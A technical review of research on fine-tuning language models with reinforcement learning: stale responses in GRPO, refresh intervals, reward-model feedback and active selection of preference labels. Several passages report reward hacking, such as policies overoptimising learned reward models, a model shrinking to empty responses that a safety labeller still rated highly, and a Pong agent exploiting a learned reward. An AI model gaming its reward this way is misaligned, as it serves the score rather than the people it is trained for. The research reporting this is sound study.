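GRPO usually makes about four updates on each batch of responses before the policy generates new ones. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, raised this to 1,024. Every run made 4,096 updates and used the same total number of generated responses. Standard training generated them in 1,024 rounds, and the version with more updates per batch in four. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, so reward-model error did not affect the results.

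With its usual settings, GRPO learned less from the old responses because, like PPO, it limits changes in a token's probability to 20 per cent. Over hundreds of updates, more and more tokens reached the limit, and accuracy levelled off. When Tian and colleagues relaxed the limits so that a token's probability could fall to zero or rise fivefold, the policy learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

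They traced the collapse to responses with below-average scores. For example, a wrong answer might contain a token that had a probability of 50 per cent when the policy generated it. Repeated updates could lower this to 0.004 per cent, less than a ten-thousandth of its original value, so the policy would almost never reach the text that follows. But GRPO weights each later token only by that token's own ratio, which may still be near 1, so it keeps lowering those tokens' probabilities at close to full strength. A full correction would also multiply in the ratios of all the earlier tokens, which would cut the weight more than ten-thousandfold.

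Masking experiments supported this explanation. Training still collapsed when Tian and colleagues blocked updates only on the tokens whose probability had fallen below the threshold, but it remained stable when they blocked updates on the tokens that came afterwards. Their method, μ-GRPO, combines the relaxed limits with a rule that the optimiser ignores any below-average response containing a token below the threshold.

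The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | GRPO, 4 updates per refresh | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

μ-GRPO recovered the lost accuracy on four of the five models, and most of it on Qwen3-Base-8B. Training was also about 1.5 times as fast on average, since the system switched less often between writing responses and learning from them. In a coding test, μ-GRPO scored 38.6 per cent after 46 hours and standard GRPO scored 39.3 per cent after 99 hours.

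Tian and colleagues tested each policy every 200 updates and reported its best average on these same benchmarks. Choosing the best of about 20 versions inflates every method's score and can hide a collapse late in training.

Some refreshing of the data still helped. With the number of updates held at 4,096, μ-GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.3 per cent with eight rounds of generation, 48.0 with four, 46.1 with two and 45.7 with one. The one-round run, in which the starting model wrote all the responses, still beat the 41.8 per cent that standard GRPO scored with four rounds.

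### Comparing the effect sizes

These results change the answer to whether fresh data matter more than the optimiser. Each row below comes from one set of experiments, and all figures are percentage points:

| Experiment | Gain from fresher responses | Difference between optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 | 29.9 | 7.9 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, average of four instruction scores | 21.8 | 3.2 |
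| Lanchantin and colleagues, Math500 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Tian and colleagues, average of five models | 5.8 | 6.1 |

The first three rows compare DPO with GRPO, both training on fresh responses, and the choice of optimiser matters little. The last row compares standard GRPO with μ-GRPO, both training on responses up to 1,024 updates old, and there the optimiser matters as much as freshness.

Refresh frequency and choice of optimiser interact, so no single figure can describe how much either matters. When responses are fresh, the policy's current probabilities are close to those when the responses were generated, so the optimisers have little mismatch to handle. As responses age, the mismatch grows and the optimisers handle it differently. Standard GRPO discards much of the signal, GRPO with relaxed limits eventually collapses, and μ-GRPO keeps most of the useful part. A team that refreshes often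 can therefore choose an optimiser largely on cost and convenience, but if refreshing is expensive, the choice may determine whether training works.

The figures for stale responses come mostly from mathematics tasks, where the scorer makes few mistakes. Old responses scored by a flawed reward model might cause other problems, and μ-GRPO's rule for ignoring responses wouldn't correct a wrong score.

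### Refresh interval and learning rate

Counting updates is also an imperfect way to measure staleness, because updates differ in size. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the refresh interval and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO. In the main grid, every run remained stable if

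refresh interval × learning rate ≤ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

and every run collapsed if the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, for example, training was stable with a refresh every 8 updates and collapsed with one every 16. Doubling the interval thus required roughly halving the learning rate.

A lower learning rate can also postpone a collapse without preventing it. The unstable Llama runs all failed when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the refresh interval. This took 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 320 at 10⁻⁷. At the lower rate, with a refresh every 32 updates, an experiment that ended after 300 updates would have missed the collapse and made the interval look safe. Four runs with the same interval and slightly lower learning rates continued for about 1,400 updates without failing.

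These limits don't carry over to other set-ups. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, DPO trained successfully with an interval of 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The product of the two is about 31 times the smallest product that made GRPO collapse. DPO may tolerate old responses better, but those runs also used an AdamW setting that shrinks small updates. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, standard GRPO didn't collapse even with 1,024 updates per refresh. Neither paper's experiments isolate why training didn't collapse.

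Results for the same method can also conflict. In Tian and colleagues' test with 1,024 updates per refresh, M2PO, an earlier variant of GRPO for stale responses, came within 0.2 points of standard GRPO on Qwen3-Base-8B. *GAC* (2026) reports that M2PO scored 4 to 5 points below fully synchronised training on Qwen3-8B at a staleness of only 16 updates. *GAC*'s own method, which controls how closely successive gradients align, scored 53.7 per cent, against 53.8 for synchronised training. Such comparisons probably depend on tuning as well as on the update rule.

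Logs from a live training system can also make old responses look worse than they are. In *DORA* (2026), responses from the current policy were correct 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for responses one version old. The difference disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems tend to produce long answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy updates. However, an old response can be as accurate as a new one and still teach the current policy less.

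Tasks with many steps give another reason to refresh the data. When an agent searches the web over several turns, the value of an early search depends on how the agent will use the results, which changes during training. *RTPO* (2026) describes a method that trains the last turn first and works backwards. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research questions, Qwen3-8B scored 29.13 per cent when the current policy wrote the later turns and 23.30 per cent when the starting policy wrote them. These percentages match 30 and 24 correct answers out of 103, so the difference may be six questions.

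### Refreshing the feedback

Fresh responses can't correct a scorer that has become inaccurate. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) also refreshed the feedback. The policy, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, planned a first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed assessment of a plan and then scoring it.

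Asking the expert about every plan would be too expensive with people, so a second copy of Haiku 4.5 scored most of them. In the most successful method, this copy learned to reproduce the expert's assessments:

1. The expert assesses plans from the starting policy, and the reward model trains on the assessments.
2. The policy trains against the reward model for 250 steps.
3. The expert assesses new plans from the current policy, and the reward model trains on those too.
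4. The policy continues from where it stopped, and the last two steps repeat.

Ye and Benton measure success as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 per cent is the starting policy's score and 100 per cent is the score after training directly on the expert's ratings. That training used up to about 100,000 ratings and raised the score by 18 points.

| How the plans received scores | Gap recovered | Expert samples |
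|---|---|---|
| Expert rates every plan | 100% by definition | Up to about 100,000 |
| Haiku 4.5 without expert feedback | 39% | Only to detect overoptimisation |
| Haiku 4.5 with a marking guide, revised during training | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 trained on expert assessments, refreshed every 250 steps | 100% | About 10 times fewer |

The last method used 6,000 initial assessments and 3,000 more at each refresh, but worked equally well with half as many. Revising the marking guide helped little more after the first round, and the result was no better than using Haiku 4.5 without feedback. Refreshing helped only when the reward model could learn from what the expert had written.

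A second experiment showed that the form of the feedback matters too. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. Training recovered the whole gap with 20,000 initial assessments and 10,000 more every 800 steps, and about 80 per cent of it with 3,000 initial assessments and 1,500 more every 500 steps. Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on only the expert's numerical scores, using as much data as in the larger run. Each refresh brought this model back into line with the expert, but the policy overoptimised within 200 steps every time. Frequent refreshing may therefore partly compensate for a fragile reward model, and richer feedback can allow longer intervals between refreshes.

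These results don't show how much of the gain came from refreshing the data. Measuring that would require a comparison with a reward model trained once, on the same total number of assessments, all from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues' offline, periodic and online methods come closer to that comparison. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and used the same simulated expert to supply the feedback and measure the final performance.

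They also tested whether some responses were more useful to ask about than others. They chose from about 100 candidates, taking either those whose reward model scores varied most between repeated gradings or those on which the reward model and the expert disagreed most. Neither rule produced a better grader than random choice. This test covered only grading prompts, which can hold 5 to 10 assessments. The results of two prompts written from the same assessments differed more than the average results of the selection rules did, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

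## Experiments comparing selection rules with simulated labellers

Ye and Benton's test of selection rules was small, because a grading prompt holds only a few assessments. Other researchers have tested selection on tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model or the policy itself. Their results range from a tenfold reduction in labels to no improvement over random choice.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

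The tenfold saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Their 200,000 training prompts cover writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other common tasks. Each prompt appears once and yields one comparison for the simulated labeller to judge.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration, which picks pairs by ensemble disagreement, reached the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

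One problem that Asghari and colleagues use as an example is to find how far a person walked, if walking at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h would have covered 20 km more. The offline policy set up the right equation but made an algebra mistake and answered that none of the four options was correct. The information-directed policy gave a shorter response with the correct answer, 50 km. Asghari and colleagues picked such examples because they are simple and extreme, so they illustrate the gain but don't show how large it is overall.

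Online training worked this well only after they fixed a stability problem. In earlier online methods, the win rate rises and then falls sharply. The policy's training signal for a response is p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.73 for one response, that response gets +0.23 and the other gets −0.23. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its own past parameters. Because that average moves with the policy, the penalty slows changes in the policy but doesn't keep it close to the starting model.

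A team can keep a copy of the policy from before the collapse, or lower the learning rate so that the collapse comes later. Asghari and colleagues tried both, and both gave lower win rates than their own solution, the affirmative nudge. This adds a small positive constant ε to every signal:

signal = p − ½ + ε

If ε were 0.05, the two responses in the example would get +0.28 and −0.18. The policy would still learn which response is better, but training would raise the probability of good responses more strongly than it would lower the probability of bad ones.

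The policy draws each token from its five most probable candidates, so adding a positive constant to every signal raises the total probability of those five. The nudge therefore probably helps by keeping probability from shifting to tokens that the policy never samples and that training never corrects. If the responses were ordinary samples from the policy, the constant would leave the average update unchanged, as the baseline does in REINFORCE. This explanation is inferred from the update rule, and the experiment shows only that training with the nudge doesn't collapse.

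### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares the best method with the worst, so it combines the gain from fresh data with the gain from selection. Of the four methods plotted, the three that refresh their data (periodic, online and information-directed) do much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration does best. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring a large gain, but they state the saving in labels only for the two together.

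The online and offline methods also differ in how many responses they generate and which pairs they train on. For every label, the online method generates 32 responses, half to the query's prompt and half to another prompt. It then trains the policy on four distinct pairs of these responses, mostly pairing a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. The offline method generates about four responses per label and trains the policy on one random pair. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh data may therefore come from extra computation and clearer contrasts within pairs.

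The gap between online training and information-directed exploration is easier to interpret, because the two differ mainly in which pair is labelled. The gap is good evidence that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement can beat choosing them at random, even when the random pairs are fresh, but it comes from a single policy size and a simulated labeller.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion labels offline, a thousandfold saving. They extrapolate each method's win rate with the curve

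w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and each method has its own constants a and b. In moving from the measured result to the projected one, the information-directed label count grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million. The matching offline count grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. This requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected saving would be about 230-fold.

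The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, which is impossible on some prompts. For example, if the starting model already gives the correct one-word answer to a question about sentiment, even a perfect policy can only tie with it. Once either curve levels off, the projected saving could become much smaller or much larger, so the thousandfold figure is far less certain than the tenfold one.

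### Nine selection rules on responses from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues tested a wider range of rules, but on responses from other models. They took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, and had 30 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters write a response to each. A selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen model scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The response with the higher average score was labelled as preferred.

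The finished datasets are then used to train 8-billion-parameter models, including a reward model and policies trained with DPO, IPO or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that drops the starting model from the loss and adjusts for response length. The labelling loop updates only the ensemble that picks the pairs. None of the responses come from the policy, so the data are off-policy.

Five of the nine rules use the ensemble: InfoMax, double Thompson sampling (DTS), MaxMinLCB, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB. The other four don't:

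- **Random** picks any two responses.
- **UltraFeedback's own rule** has the judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the other three.
- **MaxMin** has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.
- **DeltaQwen** pairs responses from Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, using Geng and colleagues' method of preferring the larger model's response without a judge.

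The table gives each rule's gain over the starting model in percentage points. The policy columns average four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general chat. The last column is for RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The quality gap is the difference between the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Quality gap | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
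|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
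| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 33.9 |

The DPO results follow the quality gap closely. The four rules with a gap above 1.5 gained between 11 and 14 points, and the five with a gap below 1 gained less than 5. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as intended, but then compared one excellent response with another, which gave DPO little to learn from.

InfoMax failed for a different reason. Large recent models nearly always score well, so the ensemble's uncertainty about them is low. Small, older models sometimes write good responses but often don't, so uncertainty is highest for them and InfoMax keeps picking their responses. Even the preferred responses in its pairs averaged 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random selection. But a reward model trained on InfoMax's data was about as good as one trained on random pairs, so comparisons that are nearly useless for DPO can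 still be useful for training a reward model.

The poor results for DTS contrast with those of Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) that DTS performed best among the rules they tried. They updated only the reward model, not the language model. This may explain part of the difference, because a reward model used to pick the best of several responses has to distinguish between good ones. It doesn't explain all of it, since DTS also did worse than random choice in Melikidze and colleagues' own reward-model test.

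DRTS beat random choice by 8.1 points under DPO, but by only 3.5 under IPO and 1.5 under SimPO. In a separate test, the average SimPO result had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across random seeds, so the SimPO lead may be noise. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised the score more in this experiment than switching from random choice to DRTS, since random pairs with SimPO scored 16.6 points and DRTS pairs with DPO scored 12.7.

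The chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of this. Random pairs produced a gain of 7.7 points on it under DPO and 49.6 under SimPO. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS's lead over random choice still fell, from about 4.7 points under DPO to 1.3 under SimPO. The largest change was in InfoMax's IPO policy, which went from solving 75.8 per cent of the grade-school mathematics problems to solving 0.1 per cent.

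### The one-sixth claim and its limits

Melikidze and colleagues say that their method can match or beat earlier ones with one-sixth of the labelled data. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB trained better policies than 60,000 pairs from random choice, UltraFeedback's rule or the dueling-bandit rules. With IPO and SimPO, random choice did well only on large datasets. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

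The claim concerns the number of labels, not the amount of computing. Each prompt still needs 30 responses before a rule can choose between them, and generating them took about 600 GPU-hours. The main results also slightly favour the ensemble-based rules, because Melikidze and colleagues tuned each of these rules over a grid of 12 settings, based on the resulting models' performance. Random choice had no such settings to tune.

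They later repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds. The average DPO gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points, a little below the 12.7 and 12.0 in the table but far above the 4.6 for random choice. The reward-model gains, however, fell to 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the gain from the single random run. The repeated runs may not have used the settings tuned for reward models, but the evidence that selection improves training is clearly weaker for reward models than for DPO policies.

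The DPO advantage also held on three other prompt collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, where DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 8.8 to 11.4 points and random choice gained 3.3 to 5.2.

The choice of simulated labeller can also change the outcome, and a labeller that is more accurate on a benchmark doesn't necessarily train a better policy. One Skywork reward model scored 83.9 per cent on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4 per cent for the Qwen judge. But when Melikidze and colleagues used the Skywork model's scores as labels in early experiments, the resulting policies were significantly worse.

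### Saving labels by skipping prompts

AERO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, collects labels only on prompts where the models in its reward ensemble disagree, and uses the ensemble's predictions for the rest. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters serves as the labeller. It always labels the response with the higher score as preferred, so the labels contain no random noise.

Singhal and colleagues compare AERO with three other online methods:

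- **Online DPO** generates two responses per prompt and labels every pair.
- **COPO** (2025) adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses. Singhal and colleagues adapted it to generate three responses per prompt and label one pair.
- **SEA** (2024) is the closest to AERO. It also generates 20 responses and uses an ensemble of 20 heads, but it doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts need a label. The ensemble labels about 29 per cent of its pairs.

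The table shows final win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, with the number of labels in brackets:

| Policy | Before training | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 12.5 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 38.9 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

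AERO used 51 to 57 per cent fewer labels than online DPO and 30 to 40 per cent fewer than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's with the Qwen policy and matched SEA's with the two Llama policies.

The results for the two smaller policies average three seeds for AERO, SEA and COPO, but come from a single run for online DPO. Online DPO's run with Llama-3.2-1B scored 10.2 per cent after 38,400 labels and 8.8 per cent after 64,000, so a lead of a point or two over it means little. All the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy come from single runs. On Arena-Hard, after adjusting for length and formatting, that policy scored 17.0 per cent untrained, 17.2 per cent with AERO and 17.7 per cent with online DPO. It scored below 17.0 per cent with SEA and COPO.

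The comparison with online DPO doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because AERO also generates ten times as many responses and can train on pairs with a large difference in quality, chosen from 20 responses. In the Llama-3.2-1B experiments, AERO used about 160 GPU-hours over three seeds, compared with 67 for online DPO.

The ablations are more informative about selection. In one, Singhal and colleagues chose at random which prompts to send to the labeller, keeping the average share sent and everything else the same. AERO's average win rate was higher than this version's at every number of labels, and AERO did better overall with all three seeds. Choosing prompts by disagreement therefore helped. The other components mattered less, since removing the filter for ambiguous pairs and labelling with one random head instead of the ensemble's average each made only a small difference. Sending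 low-confidence predictions to the labeller as well raised the number of labels to about 38,000 and slightly lowered the win rate.

Singhal and colleagues also tested AERO without the adaptive threshold, sending a fixed share of the prompts with the highest disagreement to the labeller. With a 15 per cent share, the final win rate against the starting policy was 66.2 per cent after 10,400 labels. With 65 per cent, it was 66.8 per cent after 39,800 labels. The adaptive version scored between 63.8 and 64.6 per cent with about 27,000. Each fixed share was run only once, and the labeller also measured the win rate. Still, almost four times as many labels raised the win rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that most of them added little and that the adaptive version used far more than it needed.

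### When random choice did as well or better

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from selection. They used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 10,000 examples in each setting. The labellers included DeBERTa, a weak older reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, a safety-focused model; and three versions of GPT-5. Each labeller also judged the final win rate of the models trained on its labels.

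One experiment compared random selection with the rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which first selects prompts on which the policy's responses have high entropy, then selects pairs of responses with a large gap in implicit reward. Both methods drew pairs from the current policy and used the same number of labels.

Random choice had a higher average win rate than the selection rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, labeller and task, including all six with a GPT-5 labeller. On UltraFeedback with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, policies trained with random choice won between 53 and 58 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. Those trained with the selection rule won between 49 and 52 per cent, so they barely improved on the starting model.

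Oh and colleagues also tested general ability on a set of standard benchmarks, because a model can have a high win rate and still be seriously damaged. In one run, Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with Beaver as the labeller. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70 per cent. An empty response can't be harmful, so a safety-focused labeller may score it above a real answer.

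The table shows every combination in which either method lost more than 9 points of benchmark accuracy on average over three seeds:

| Task and labeller | Policy | Change with random choice | Change with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |
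| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Selection avoided the collapse of Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task with two labellers, but not on UltraFeedback. Overall, random choice led to large losses in six combinations and selection in three. The standard deviations are between 14 and 19 points, roughly what would result if one run in three lost about 30 points and the others lost nothing. The difference between the methods may therefore be due to a few runs. Oh and colleagues recommend against using the rule by default for this purpose.

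These collapses also account for most of the rule's successes. Selection had the higher average win rate in all six combinations where random choice had large losses. Random choice led in 16 of the 20 combinations where neither method had such losses, and selection led in the other four by 2 points or less.

The rule was also slow. On one H200 GPU, a cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. This is a serious drawback when a fast reward model supplies the labels, but it matters much less when people do. If a cycle covers 64 pairs and a person spends a minute on each, the labelling takes more than an hour, and the rule adds only about three minutes of computing.

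### Why the results conflict

Different baselines explain some of the conflict. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues compare selection with random pairs from the current policy. A team that already collects fresh labels is therefore unlikely to get another tenfold saving from selection. But baselines can't explain all of the conflict, because information-directed exploration also beat online training on random pairs, and AERO beat its own version with randomly chosen prompts.

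The choice of rule explains more. Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts, responses, judge and optimiser the same, and DPO gains still ranged from 3 points below random choice to 9 points above it. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result can't show that selection in general fails. Their rule also has a weak rationale, since it selects pairs that the policy already ranks confidently.

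An ensemble is not enough to make a selection rule work well, since InfoMax uses one and did worse than random choice under DPO. A rule seems to help when it targets uncertainty about responses that a good policy might write. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for numerical rewards on a fixed dataset. Its analysis shows that reducing uncertainty helps most in directions that good policies are likely to use, and in its experiments the competing rules did best mainly in conditions that suited their biases. When the current policy writes all the candidates, as in the work of Asghari and colleagues, uncertain pairs are automatically relevant to that policy. When 30 outside models write them, InfoMax could use its labels on responses from weak models that no good policy would imitate.

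A separate reward model probably helps too, although the evidence is less direct. It means the policy doesn't have to learn directly from the uncertain pair that the labeller judged. InfoMax's results fit this explanation: its data worked about as well as random data for training a reward model, but much worse for DPO. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. Their best version improved on offline training but fell well short of online training with a reward model. They didn't report whether selection helped in that version, which would settle the question.

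AERO trains its policy with DPO and still benefits from selection, but its ensemble partly serves as a reward model by predicting labels for pairs the labeller hasn't judged, so the policy can learn from those pairs too. Ji and colleagues' ADPO lost most of its advantage without predicted labels. Oh and colleagues' rule doesn't use them, and each label trains the policy on one pair.

Differences between candidate responses also matter. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, its DPO gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With responses from the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 9.0 points. A rule based on large differences in quality has little to choose from if every response is good. The researchers didn't test random choice on the restricted pools, so the advantage of selection there is unknown.

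A single policy's responses probably differ less than those of 30 models, which would leave less room for selection in Oh and colleagues' experiments. But Asghari and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues also each drew their candidates from a single policy, and selection helped in both cases. The number of candidates per prompt may partly explain the difference. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs and 20 form 190, whereas the rule Oh and colleagues tested compares two responses per prompt and so chooses mainly between prompts.

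Oh and colleagues attribute their result to pretraining, in which they say modern models learn so much that random responses already contain all the information alignment needs. The other experiments don't support this as a general explanation. Singhal and colleagues used instruction-tuned models of similar size from the same families and still found a benefit from choosing prompts by disagreement. The small effect of AERO's label count suggests that strong pretraining may reduce the number of labels a model needs, but some labels may still be more useful than others.

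None of these experiments compares the entropy-and-margin rule with an ensemble-based rule in the same online training system. Running both rules in Asghari and colleagues' system, with and without its reward model, would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of how the policy learns.

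## Experiments with human labellers

Reward models and language models answered the queries in all of those comparisons of selection rules. Fewer experiments have used human labellers, and most of them are older. They provide more evidence on whether fresh labels help than on which pairs to query.

### Training simulated robots with short clips

Most later work on the labelling loop builds on a 2017 project by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the score. Three processes ran side by side, none waiting for the others:

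1. The policy acted, and updated to increase the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. A program took pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. The reward model trained on the person's answers.

The person could pick either clip, call a tie, or say that the clips couldn't be compared. For every pair it sent, the program evaluated about ten candidates and kept those for which the predictions of an ensemble of three reward models had the highest variance.

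With 700 labels for each of eight robotics tasks, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels worked better than simulated ones because the labellers were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query on average. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by answering 900 queries themselves, which took less than an hour. However, each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the simulated results average several.

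On Atari games, training with 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as training with 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human labels were less effective because of labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and uneven working hours. The policy keeps changing while nobody is labelling, so if a contractor answers hundreds of queries in one sitting and then stops, those labels cover only a narrow part of the policy's behaviour. One contractor who departed from the usual schedule caused irregular progress on a robotics task.

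The project's best-known findings come from its ablations, which used simulated labels. In one, choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks than choosing them by variance. Christiano and colleagues call their variance rule a crude approximation to the value of an answer.

In another ablation, the reward model trained only on labels collected at the start of training. It learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley could repeat indefinitely.

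Later experiments with people support the finding about old labels, at least for some tasks. No comparable experiments have tested the finding about selection. Every human-labelled run in 2017 used the variance rule, so there were no runs with random pairs to compare against. Asghari and colleagues have since found that selecting queries by ensemble disagreement clearly helps, but they used a simulated labeller.

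### Collecting labels while a language model trains

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the same loop to text. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on style and summarisation tasks. In the style tasks, the model continued book passages in a positive or vividly descriptive way. In the summarisation tasks, it summarised news articles or posts from TL;DR, a Reddit dataset. Labellers picked the best of four responses, which let them compare more options for each prompt they read.

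In the online version, labels arrived throughout training. After a fraction t of the training, the number of labels required was

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N the final total. Half of the later labels were therefore due in the first 29 per cent of training. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. The reward model trained once at the beginning and then 19 more times, at equal steps in the number of labels. Each time, it started again from the original language model and made one pass through everything collected so far.

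The offline version used the same number of labels, all on responses from the original model. There was no real difference between the online and offline versions on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the two policies split the sentiment comparisons 50–50, and the online policy won 52 per cent of the descriptiveness comparisons.

In summarisation, by contrast, the online policy won 65 per cent of comparisons on news articles when each policy had 60,000 labels. For TL;DR, the paper gives 71 per cent in its introduction but 64 per cent in its table of human evaluations. The 64 per cent figure is safer because the table describes the method (1,024 posts, each decided by a majority of three labellers).

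Even that is weaker evidence than it looks, because training runs varied a lot. On TL;DR, the online policy with 60,000 labels lost 60 per cent of its comparisons with one that had 30,000. More data probably didn't make the policy worse, so chance differences between runs can apparently be large. The online policies' lead was somewhat larger and appeared on both datasets, which makes it more believable, but Ziegler and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

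Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because learning a style takes so little data. A pretrained language model can learn to recognise positive writing from a few examples, and performance was about the same with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 labels. A reward model that already generalises well can score new responses without fresh labels.

A second possible explanation is that labels on the original model's summaries covered few examples of copying from the source, and so gave little evidence about when copying works well. The trained summarisers came to copy much more often. On news articles, 10 per cent of the original model's summaries opened with the article's first three words, compared with 78 per cent of the trained policy's. On TL;DR, the share rose from 1 to 28 per cent. The offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries, which fits this explanation, but no experiment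 tested it.

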